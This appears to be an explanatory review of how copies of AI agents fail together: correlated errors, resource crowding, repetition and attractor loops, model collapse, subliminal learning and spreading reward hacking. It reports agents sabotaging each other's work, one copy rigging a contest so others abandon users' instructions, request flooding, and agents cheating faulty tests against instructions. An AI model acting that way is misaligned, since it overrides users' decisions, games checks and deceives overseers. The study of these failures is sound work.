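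### How alike copies are

Anthropic's August 2026 study of groups of agents describes several cases in which agents made the same choices. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could translate its own code.

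The matching branch names seem to come entirely from the agents' similarity, because the agents all started together and had little to copy from one another. The similar project choices are harder to interpret, because those agents could talk to each other and Anthropic gives no baseline for agents choosing independently. Talking did not lead them to choose different projects, though, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

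Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same time and lost much of their reward. In a pricing game, groups of three to eight agents cooperated to keep prices high. Even with no way to send messages, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. So copies may move together towards conflict or cooperation, depending on the game. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they won't all run on the same model.

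### Shared mistakes

Larger studies have measured how similar models are by comparing their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

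Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. They converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

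Other tasks show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

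It is less clear whether using a different model family helps. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Hossain and colleagues found more correlation within families on one set of questions but less on another. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family shared as many errors with the model it was checking as a checker from the same family did. Developers who want independent checks should therefore measure how two models' errors overlap on the actual task.

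None of these studies measured exact copies. The closest comparison is two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same base model, changing only the random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Exact copies are presumably at least as alike, although random sampling can still make their answers differ.

Similarity is harder to measure when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models give very similar responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. They also found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

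### Sixteen copies and two servers

Similarity between copies causes problems when they compete for a limited resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 copies one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B could handle two. If more copies chose a server than it could handle, a lottery decided which jobs it would process.

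In one test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the copies could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 copies first chose server A, where six succeeded. The other ten saw that server B had been idle and all moved there, where two succeeded. The remaining eight then all went back to A. A well-coordinated group could have finished in two rounds, but these groups needed four. When the researchers hid the counts, the copies that had failed mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

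The first rush to A was a correlated failure, because the copies had nothing to react to yet. The later swings were feedback, because the copies were reacting to crowding they had caused. This is negative feedback that overshoots, as in a bee colony whose workers all start fanning at the same temperature. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes earlier research in which simple programs competed for a limited resource. The programs swung between overusing and underusing it when they reasoned alike, but stayed close to its capacity when their strategies varied.

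Ezaki and colleagues then ruled out any influence between copies. Nine copies had one last chance to choose, and none could see what the others were doing. If x of them choose A and the rest choose B, the servers complete

min(x, 6) + min(9 − x, 2)

jobs. Seven at A and two at B would complete eight jobs, while nine at A complete only six. The copies had just read a correct notice that A was working again after a failure. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the valid requests went to A and B stood idle. Copies that chose independently, with a 74 per cent chance of picking A, would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

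To confirm that shared input was the cause, the researchers added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. Groups of nine GPT-6.1 Sol copies completed 7.25 jobs on average when each copy had a different number, but only 5.12 when all nine had the same one. Both arrangements used the same set of prompts, grouped differently, and the overall share of requests sent to A was almost identical. The difference in completed jobs therefore came from whether copies in the same group had the same input. Different numbers did not help copies of Claude Haiku 5.5, which chose A whatever their numbers were.

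Copies given identical prompts can still act differently, but a shared random identifier in the prompt can lead them to act alike. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four copies to decide separately whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one-third taking part. Without an identifier in the prompt, copies of GPT-6 Sol were unanimous 39 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from independent choices. When all four saw the same random identifier, they were unanimous 91 per cent of the time, compared with the 19 per cent expected from independent choices. They seem to have read the identifier as a number and taken part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

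The way software describes a shared situation can also determine whether copies synchronise. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of a GPT model synchronised when they read numerical summaries of the others' positions but not when they read histograms. Copies of a Claude model did the reverse in one of the settings.

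Mixing models doesn't always help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) had seven models from up to three families compete for a shared resource, and found that mixing families made overload worse when the resource was scarce. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current agents.

### A queue flooded with requests

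In the server experiment, each copy could send only one request per round. Anthropic removed that kind of limit when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per accepted job.

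Suppose ten copies each want to run one job a minute, but the system they share accepts only five a minute. At first each copy sends one request a minute, and half the requests succeed. Each copy then has good reason to send requests twice as often, because if it were the only one to do so, it would get about 0.9 jobs a minute instead of 0.5.

But the other nine copies are in the same position and also double their requests. The system now receives 20 requests a minute and still accepts five, so each copy gets half a job a minute, as before. Only a quarter of requests now succeed, so doubling again seems necessary. After 11 doublings, each copy sends about 34 requests a second and still gets half a job a minute.

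More generally, suppose n copies each want s jobs a minute and the system can accept c. If each copy sends r requests a minute and the system is full, a request succeeds with probability c/(nr). To get s jobs at that rate of success, a copy would have to send

s ÷ c/(nr) = (ns/c) × r

requests. Each adjustment therefore multiplies the number of requests by ns/c, the jobs wanted divided by the jobs the system can accept. This is the loop gain. It is 2 in the example, but a single copy using the same system would have a gain of 0.2 and no reason to speed up. If handling refusals also uses bandwidth, c falls as the requests increase, and the gain rises further.

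Anthropic's figures don't show whether the agents in its experiment escalated in this way. They may all have written very fast programs from the start, which would be a correlated failure with the same result. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes that simpler problem, in which several agents each make a sensible request to a shared server and the total is more than the server can handle. To tell the two apart, researchers could give one copy a private queue and control the refusal rate themselves. If the copy polls 30 times a second even when refusals are rare, the similarity between copies explains the flood. If it speeds up only as refusals increase, there is a feedback loop. The agents' stated purpose was to get their jobs through, so some escalation seems likely.

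### Three copies with conflicting instructions

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model fought over the same program. The researchers told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. The program was on a machine that all three could change, and at first none had any information about the others. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, over four hours.

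Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as another copy's.

The loop can start without any hostility. One copy installs its version of the program, and a second finds its own version gone and puts it back. Both now have evidence of an opponent, so each adds some protection, such as a script that removes rival versions. This looks like a stronger attack to the other copies, and they escalate in response. Once the scripts are running, they can keep removing rival versions without any copy making a new decision.

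The copies clashed because their instructions could not all be carried out, not because of feedback, so three different models would have clashed too. The copies' shared suspicion was probably a correlated failure. Feedback occurred when the conflict escalated, as each defence provoked a stronger one. One could measure how much feedback contributed by pitting a single copy against a simple script that keeps restoring the old program but never escalates. If the copy used just as much force against the script, its own persistence would be enough to explain its behaviour.

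The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, which required all three copies to agree. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one copy locking the others out, or were never settled. In some runs, all but one of the copies gave up. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours.

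Truces became possible when copies realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they left apologies in files or in notes attached to their code changes, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. A copy that understands why its work keeps disappearing has less reason to escalate, so the loop gain falls. Locking the others out also ends the loop, because it cuts the connection between them, but it leaves the most forceful copy in control.

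Similarity may even have helped the copies reach the truces. Suppose each of the three copies has a 70 per cent chance of being willing to stop. All three will be willing 34 per cent of the time if they decide independently, and 70 per cent of the time if they always decide alike.

The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, one copy locked the others out and later reversed this. In several others, the copies held a contest over which programming language performed best. In one of these, the copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers eventually abandoned their users' instructions. That ended the conflict, but the copies had made a decision that belonged to the users. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can be quicker to use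 force. Anderson adds that more aggressive training could make agents so eager to finish their tasks that subtle mistakes lead to surprising conflicts, even when the agents are supposed to cooperate.

### Sixteen agents and the same bug

Copies can also get in each other's way when they have the same goal. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by putting a small file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

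Running 16 agents at once worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agents could narrow the search by recompiling some of those files with GCC. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files. Afterwards they still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

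The agents all hit the same bug, which was a correlated failure, but it had little to do with their being copies. Sixteen human programmers would have hit it too, because the compiler failed at the same point for everyone. The agents did influence each other through the overwriting, but Carlini doesn't describe it as getting worse over time, so this seems to have been a standstill rather than a runaway loop.

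Wilson Lin of the coding company Cursor describes something closer to a loop in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The team at first required every change to be completely correct before an agent could submit it. A single small error then stopped the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other's changes. If each attempted fix has a 10 per cent chance of causing a new error, one agent per error gives a loop gain of 0.1, so errors die out. With 20 agents per error, the gain is 2, and errors multiply until every agent is busy fixing them.

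An earlier Cursor system used locks, as Carlini's did, but they slowed 20 agents to the output of two or three, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor's agents all had to lock the same coordination file, while Carlini's locked individual tasks, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Cursor eventually had some agents plan the work and others carry out separate tasks, each on its own copy of the code. It also accepted a few errors at any one time, and their number stayed small and steady.

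Some newer models avoid conflicts by working separately. When Anthropic had groups of 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game, the agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the finished version. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a lot of work on shared files.

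With suitable tools, much larger teams can share their work. For a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, Anthropic stored theorem statements separately from their proofs and described each statement in plain language so that agents could find and reuse earlier results. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof using a shared database and several layers of safety controls.

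## What happens when copies feed on each other's text?

Copies that read each other's text can drift into repetition, because a language model tends to continue patterns already in its context. A slower loop forms when one model's output becomes training data for the next.

### Why repetition breeds repetition

Much of the text that models learn from is repetitive. Songs have choruses and tables have rows in the same format, so a model learns that what has already appeared in a text will probably appear again. Some parts of the network, called induction heads, find an earlier place where the current words occurred and raise the probability of whatever came next there. Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that each repetition of a sentence raises the chance of another.

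Agents run into this when an action fails. The software around an agent normally adds the failed tool call (the text the agent wrote to use a tool) and the error message to the context, so that the model can do better next time. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured whether this helps. The study tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, and compared the probabilities of four possible calls, one of them correct. Recording a failed call raised its average probability from 6 to 54 per cent. If the models had always written the most likely next piece of text, they would have repeated the failed call exactly in an average of 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rate ranged from 43 per cent for the smallest model to zero for two of the others.

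To test whether small models fail to understand error messages, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call. The presence of the failed call alone accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. Rewording the error message or adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls made no clear difference to the probability of repeating the call. But when the error message quoted the call, so that the same text appeared twice, the probability roughly doubled.

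Repeated failures strengthened the effect. In the two models Gumaan tested for this, the call was typically 28 times as likely after a second failure as after the first, and a third failure doubled that likelihood.

A copy can be much more likely to get stuck repeating a failed call if each repeat raises the probability of the next. If the probability stays at 50 per cent, the copy will repeat the call five times in a row in 3 per cent of cases. If the odds start at 50:50 but triple with each repeat, the probabilities are 50, 75, 90, 96 and 99 per cent, and the copy will repeat the call five times in a row in 32 per cent of cases. Almost none of the copies that reach that point would ever stop by chance. Gumaan's increases shrank with each failure, so real copies are probably more likely to stop than those in this example.

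Deleting failed calls from a model's record can make it repeat them more often. Gumaan had one small model work through 24 tasks, always choosing the most likely next piece of text. With the usual record, which kept failed calls, 31 per cent of the model's failed calls exactly repeated an earlier one. When the software deleted failed calls, the figure rose to 80 per cent, because the model was given the same context again and produced the same output. Replacing each failed call with a short description of the failure gave 16 per cent, although with so few tasks the drop from 31 per cent could be due to chance.

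These numbers may not hold for the far larger models that companies use as agents today. Within each model family, the larger model had the weaker effect. If that trend continued, the effect would vanish at about 38 billion weights, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which single model is left out, and Gumaan argues against relying on it. Some informal evidence points to improvement. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that experienced testers had seen earlier Claude models acknowledge a mistaken pattern and then immediately repeat it, and that Claude Mythos Preview was the first they had seen correct the pattern after acknowledging it.

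Copies in a group also read each other's failed attempts, so when one copy makes a mistake, every copy that has the mistake in its context may become more likely to repeat it. This tendency may also be part of why agents copy cheats from shared records.

### Two copies with nothing to do

In May 2025 Anthropic described conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were given little more than permission to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or stretches of empty space. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times in each, and one conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

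Anthropic called this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many different starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. In *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish attribute the drift to a slight tendency towards warmth that compounds over many turns. If each reply were 10 per cent warmer than the last, warmth would roughly double after seven replies and grow 17-fold after 30.

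Another of Anthropic's results fits this explanation. Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual language appeared. Having a task reduced the drift but did not always prevent it. In automated safety tests that gave Opus 4 tasks or roles, about 13 per cent of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the same drift in a real business. An agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices, and Anthropic gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash running on the same model. The two had a channel for discussing strategy. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In the exchange that Anthropic published, the agents congratulate each other on an "ultimate final" achievement, and one agent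 replies to the other's congratulations.

The agents gave a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes in that exchange, but the figure may be no more reliable than their claim to have customers on four continents. The project used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic doesn't say which model produced the exchange. Firmer prompts eventually stopped the chatting. The manager also did little to check Claudius's generosity, approving lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributes the two agents' common blind spots to their shared model.

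### The ending changed, but the looping didn't

For its April 2026 report, Anthropic ran a similar test on a series of Claude models, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The spiritual ending was gone from the 4.5 generation onwards, but more than half of the conversations between copies of the newest models still ended in another kind of loop.

| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
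|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations, symbols and emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One announced that it would let the next symbol be the last word, the other thanked it, and the goodbyes went on. Anthropic found that some conversations began with a small joint project, but this structure faded within a few turns. The change in endings suggests that training can remove a particular attractor without stopping the looping, at least when the copies have no outside goal.

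It is harder to say what the latest Claude models do, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 has no section on conversations between copies, and neither does the September card for Mythos 5.1.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that copies of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached the spiritual bliss attractor in the first half of their conversations and stayed there. Anthropic, however, had found no such endings in Sonnet 4.5. Different definitions may explain the disagreement, because the paper also counted "symbolic compression", which could include the emoji exchanges that Anthropic put in a separate category. The paper also used Sonnet 4.5 itself to classify the conversations.

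According to *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, copies of GPT-5.2 tend to drift into engineering rather than spirituality. In one conversation, two copies kept revising a template for a "Growth Contract", and each asked the other for personal details that neither had. In a workplace, a loop like this would be harder to notice than a page of spiral emoji because it looks like work.

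Pairing different models doesn't reliably break the pattern. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. When paired with a copy, each model reached a characteristic end state, whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku drew its partners into commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A mixed group could therefore end up in the state its most influential model would have reached with copies of itself.

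### A conversation that lasted nine days

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up a long exchange between two agents, Ash and Flux, both running on the open model Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, files and a shared chat server. A researcher told each of them to answer whatever the other posted with some thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word). During that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

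The incident that inspired this test was a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, so their owner panicked and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them to continue every few messages. The team's other attempts to create a loop had mixed results. Ash stopped checking some files after about three minutes because nothing had changed. In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy and began posting its source code to compare, but it recognized the mistake within about six minutes. A third request left two background programs running with no stopping condition, although there was no ongoing conversation.

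So the nine-day exchange is good evidence that agents may not end a loop they have instructions to maintain, but it is only weak evidence that they start such loops themselves. The exchange was also slow, at about 6,700 tokens a day. With only two participants, each message can get at most one reply, so the number of messages cannot grow exponentially.

With more copies, it can. Suppose n copies share a channel and each answers any message from another copy with probability q. On average, each message then draws

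(n − 1)q

replies, which is the loop gain. Two copies that answer 95 per cent of the time have a gain of 0.95, and a single message leads to an average of 20 in total. Ten copies that answer only 20 per cent of the time have a gain of 1.8, and the tenth round of replies would contain about 360 messages. To keep the gain below 1, each of the ten would have to ignore at least eight messages out of nine. Copies that seem to know when to stop in a pair may therefore overwhelm a larger group.

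### Three copies and no topic

A conversation can keep returning to the same ideas without repeating the exact words. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three copies that talked with no topic, roles or goal. Each copy could see recent messages and retrieve older ones, but received no outside input. The main experiment tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three conversations of 1,000 rounds for each model.

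The researchers counted the different words a group used and separately measured its range of meaning. They turned the text of every ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. The researchers used this distance to measure how far each conversation moved from its first ten rounds and how far apart separate conversations were.

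The conversations' vocabulary kept growing, but their meaning changed little. The average distance between the second half of a conversation and its start was only 0.19. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged 0.14 further on the same scale. Separate groups running on the same model also stayed close to one another, although different models moved towards different themes.

"Collapse" may be too strong a word. A small distance from the start mostly indicates that a conversation never went far, not that it lost a range it once had. Kong and colleagues also measured the variety of meanings in equal amounts of text from early and late in the conversations, and it fell by only 0.02 on a scale that runs up to 1. The people on Reddit also had different lives and interests to draw on, while the three copies of one model had almost nothing except their shared training.

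Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change to widen the narrow range, including mixed models, groups of up to ten, prompts that asked for diversity and random disturbances every 30 rounds, but none reliably helped. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2 made one model use about 36 times as many different words, but the distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to produce diverse output made separate conversations differ more, but only because each filled up with different nonsense.

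Copies tend to follow one another's choices, but Kong and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this conformity is the main cause of the narrowing. First, they altered a small Llama model's internal activity to reduce its bias towards agreeing by 58 per cent, and the conversations narrowed as before. Second, a single model that read only its own earlier text showed the same early movement and levelling off, so agreement between copies can't be necessary for the pattern.

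They propose that ordinary text generation is responsible. Each message makes common words and ideas more prominent in the context, so they become more likely in the next message, while rare ones disappear. In the small Llama model, components that copy earlier text grew slightly stronger over the conversation. When these components were active, the text they pointed to was the most likely continuation 61 per cent of the time.

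This argument shows only that conformity is not the whole explanation, which is all Kong and colleagues claim. They tested one way of reducing agreement in one small model, so conformity might still add to the narrowing in a group. The single-copy result is more persuasive. It means that the narrowing is a feedback loop between a model and its own text, which can happen without other copies but can also involve them.

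However, the loss of variety can be harder to notice in a group. The groups kept finding new words for similar content, while the single model's vocabulary stayed limited along with its ideas, so someone judging variety by wording would think the groups were doing better. Working agents may lose less variety than these groups did, because they also take in information that the copies did not write, such as test results, new files and messages from people.

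### Training on the previous model's text

Kong and colleagues point out that if developers collect training data from such conversations, the data may have lost variety before training begins. An older debate concerns what happens when models are repeatedly trained on earlier models' output. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had written, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced text that bore little resemblance to the original. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture by listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this decline "model collapse".

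Chance alone can cause such a loss, even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly. Suppose each generation's text consists of N passages drawn at random from the previous generation's. An idea that appears in one passage out of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of being left out of the next 100, and once it is gone it cannot return. If diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen passages differ, each generation multiplies it on average by

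1 − 1/N.

Here the loop gain is exactly 1, so errors accumulate but are not amplified. If an idea becomes slightly too common by accident, the next generation starts from that higher level and adds new random errors.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this is an unrealistic way to train, because developers don't throw away their old data. They trained small models on children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's text replaced the previous generation's, but not when the researchers added it to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

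The calculation above shows why. After t generations of adding, each new batch makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the data, so generation t multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/(N(t + 1)²). These losses shrink so fast that, however many generations follow, they total less than a single generation of replacement. With 100 passages per generation, the remaining diversity is:

| Generations | Replacing old text | Adding to old text |
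|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.4% |

Gerstgrasser's group proved a similar limit for a simple statistical model. The result largely answers the fear that models must degrade as their text spreads across the internet. But Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued later in 2024 that even a small fixed share of synthetic text can keep a model from improving as its training data grows.

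The loop can also become a true runaway if models favour common answers. Suppose two phrasings are almost equally common and a model writes at a temperature T below 1. This multiplies a small difference between them by 1/T. If a share f of each generation's training data is human text, the loop gain is

(1 − f)/T.

At a temperature of 0.8, the gain is 1.25 with no human text and 1.125 with 10 per cent. The difference fades only if more than 20 per cent of the text is human. Keeping some human text therefore helps, but the amount needed depends on how the models write.

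### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Model collapse gradually removes variety, but training on another model's text can also add new traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Then they trained another model, the student, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent afterwards.

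Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Another teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but a student trained on them still gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

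Transfer worked mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights. Numbers from one model usually had little effect on a different model. The main exception was a pair of OpenAI models that apparently shared their starting weights.

A short derivation explains this condition. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change d, which gave it the trait. Let the matrix J describe how a change in weights changes a model's outputs on the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of training to close that gap (measured by its square) moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The part of this movement that points along d is proportional to

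dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves the distance in that direction unchanged. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so matching the same numbers need not move it towards the trait. The proof covers only small steps, but it explains why the subject of the data matters so little.

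Copies satisfy the condition exactly, because they have the same weights. If one copy acquires a bad trait through extra training and its developer then trains the others on its work logs, the trait might spread even if the developer removes every visible sign of it from the logs. The same could happen between versions of a model if a company trains each new version from the same base on the previous version's output. Merely reading the text doesn't seem to spread the trait. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in a student's context without training on them, the student did not acquire the trait.

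Later research suggests that the effect is more fragile than it first seemed and less confined to copies. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that it depends on a small number of places in the text where teachers with different biases would have written different tokens. Leaving those places out of the training mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually did too. But in 2026 Andrew Draganov and colleagues reported that a modified method, using ordinary prose instead of numbers, also passed attitudes between different models, even when they tried to filter the data. Prose may carry subtle hints that any model can learn, whereas transfer through number lists probably depended on shared weights.

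Subliminal learning becomes a runaway loop only if the trait grows from one generation to the next. If each student has the trait half as strongly as its teacher, less than 1 per cent of the original strength remains after seven generations. The trait could still grow if selection favoured the copies that had it. For example, a copy that cheated to get higher test scores might supply more of the "successful" logs that a developer selects for training. If selection more than doubled the trait's strength in the data each time, the trait would grow even though each transfer halved it.

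## How does rule-breaking spread from one copy to others?

Copies of a model that rarely break a rule on their own may break it nearly every time once they see that another copy has got away with it. Experiments have shown this with cheating on programming tests. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that shared a message board joined an attack on another company, although imitation was only part of the reason.

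### A test that honest code cannot pass

Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws, without doing the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how it spreads, with 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round it took part in). Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording its design and predictions before running it. The agents in the first 14 experiments were all copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

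Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or tailor their code to them, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

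Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Code was marked as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The gap between those two figures probably overstates the effect. They appear to come from teams that filled their own records, and a team in which nobody had cheated may simply have had a less tempting problem. In a later experiment, Vaid decided how many accepted cheats each record contained:

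| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and a single cheat produces most of it. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raises each reader's chance of cheating by 77 percentage points. In a team of 16, each agent's code has 15 readers, so one cheat adds about 12 more in the next round. With this loop gain of 12, a single cheat could spread to most of the team in one round.

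Agents started cheating without anyone planting an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Thirty of the 68 single agents that read this sentence cheated, compared with four of the 68 team members that didn't read it. But even if each agent cheated only 7 per cent of the time, and decided independently, 25 per cent of teams of four and 69 per cent of teams of 16 would have at least one cheat.

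### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat could influence other agents in two ways. It suggests that the system tolerates cheating, and it gives them an example of how to cheat. Results from three of Vaid's experiments allow a rough comparison:

| | No cheat in view | Cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that cheats are accepted | 4 of 68 (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Sign that cheats are accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

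Seeing a cheat multiplies the odds of cheating by about 29, and a sign that cheating is accepted multiplies them by about 13. Applying both factors to the starting odds of 4 to 64 predicts a cheating rate of 96 per cent, which is what Vaid found. So permission and method both seem to matter, and neither alone explains the result. The comparison isn't exact, because the left column mixes single agents with team members.

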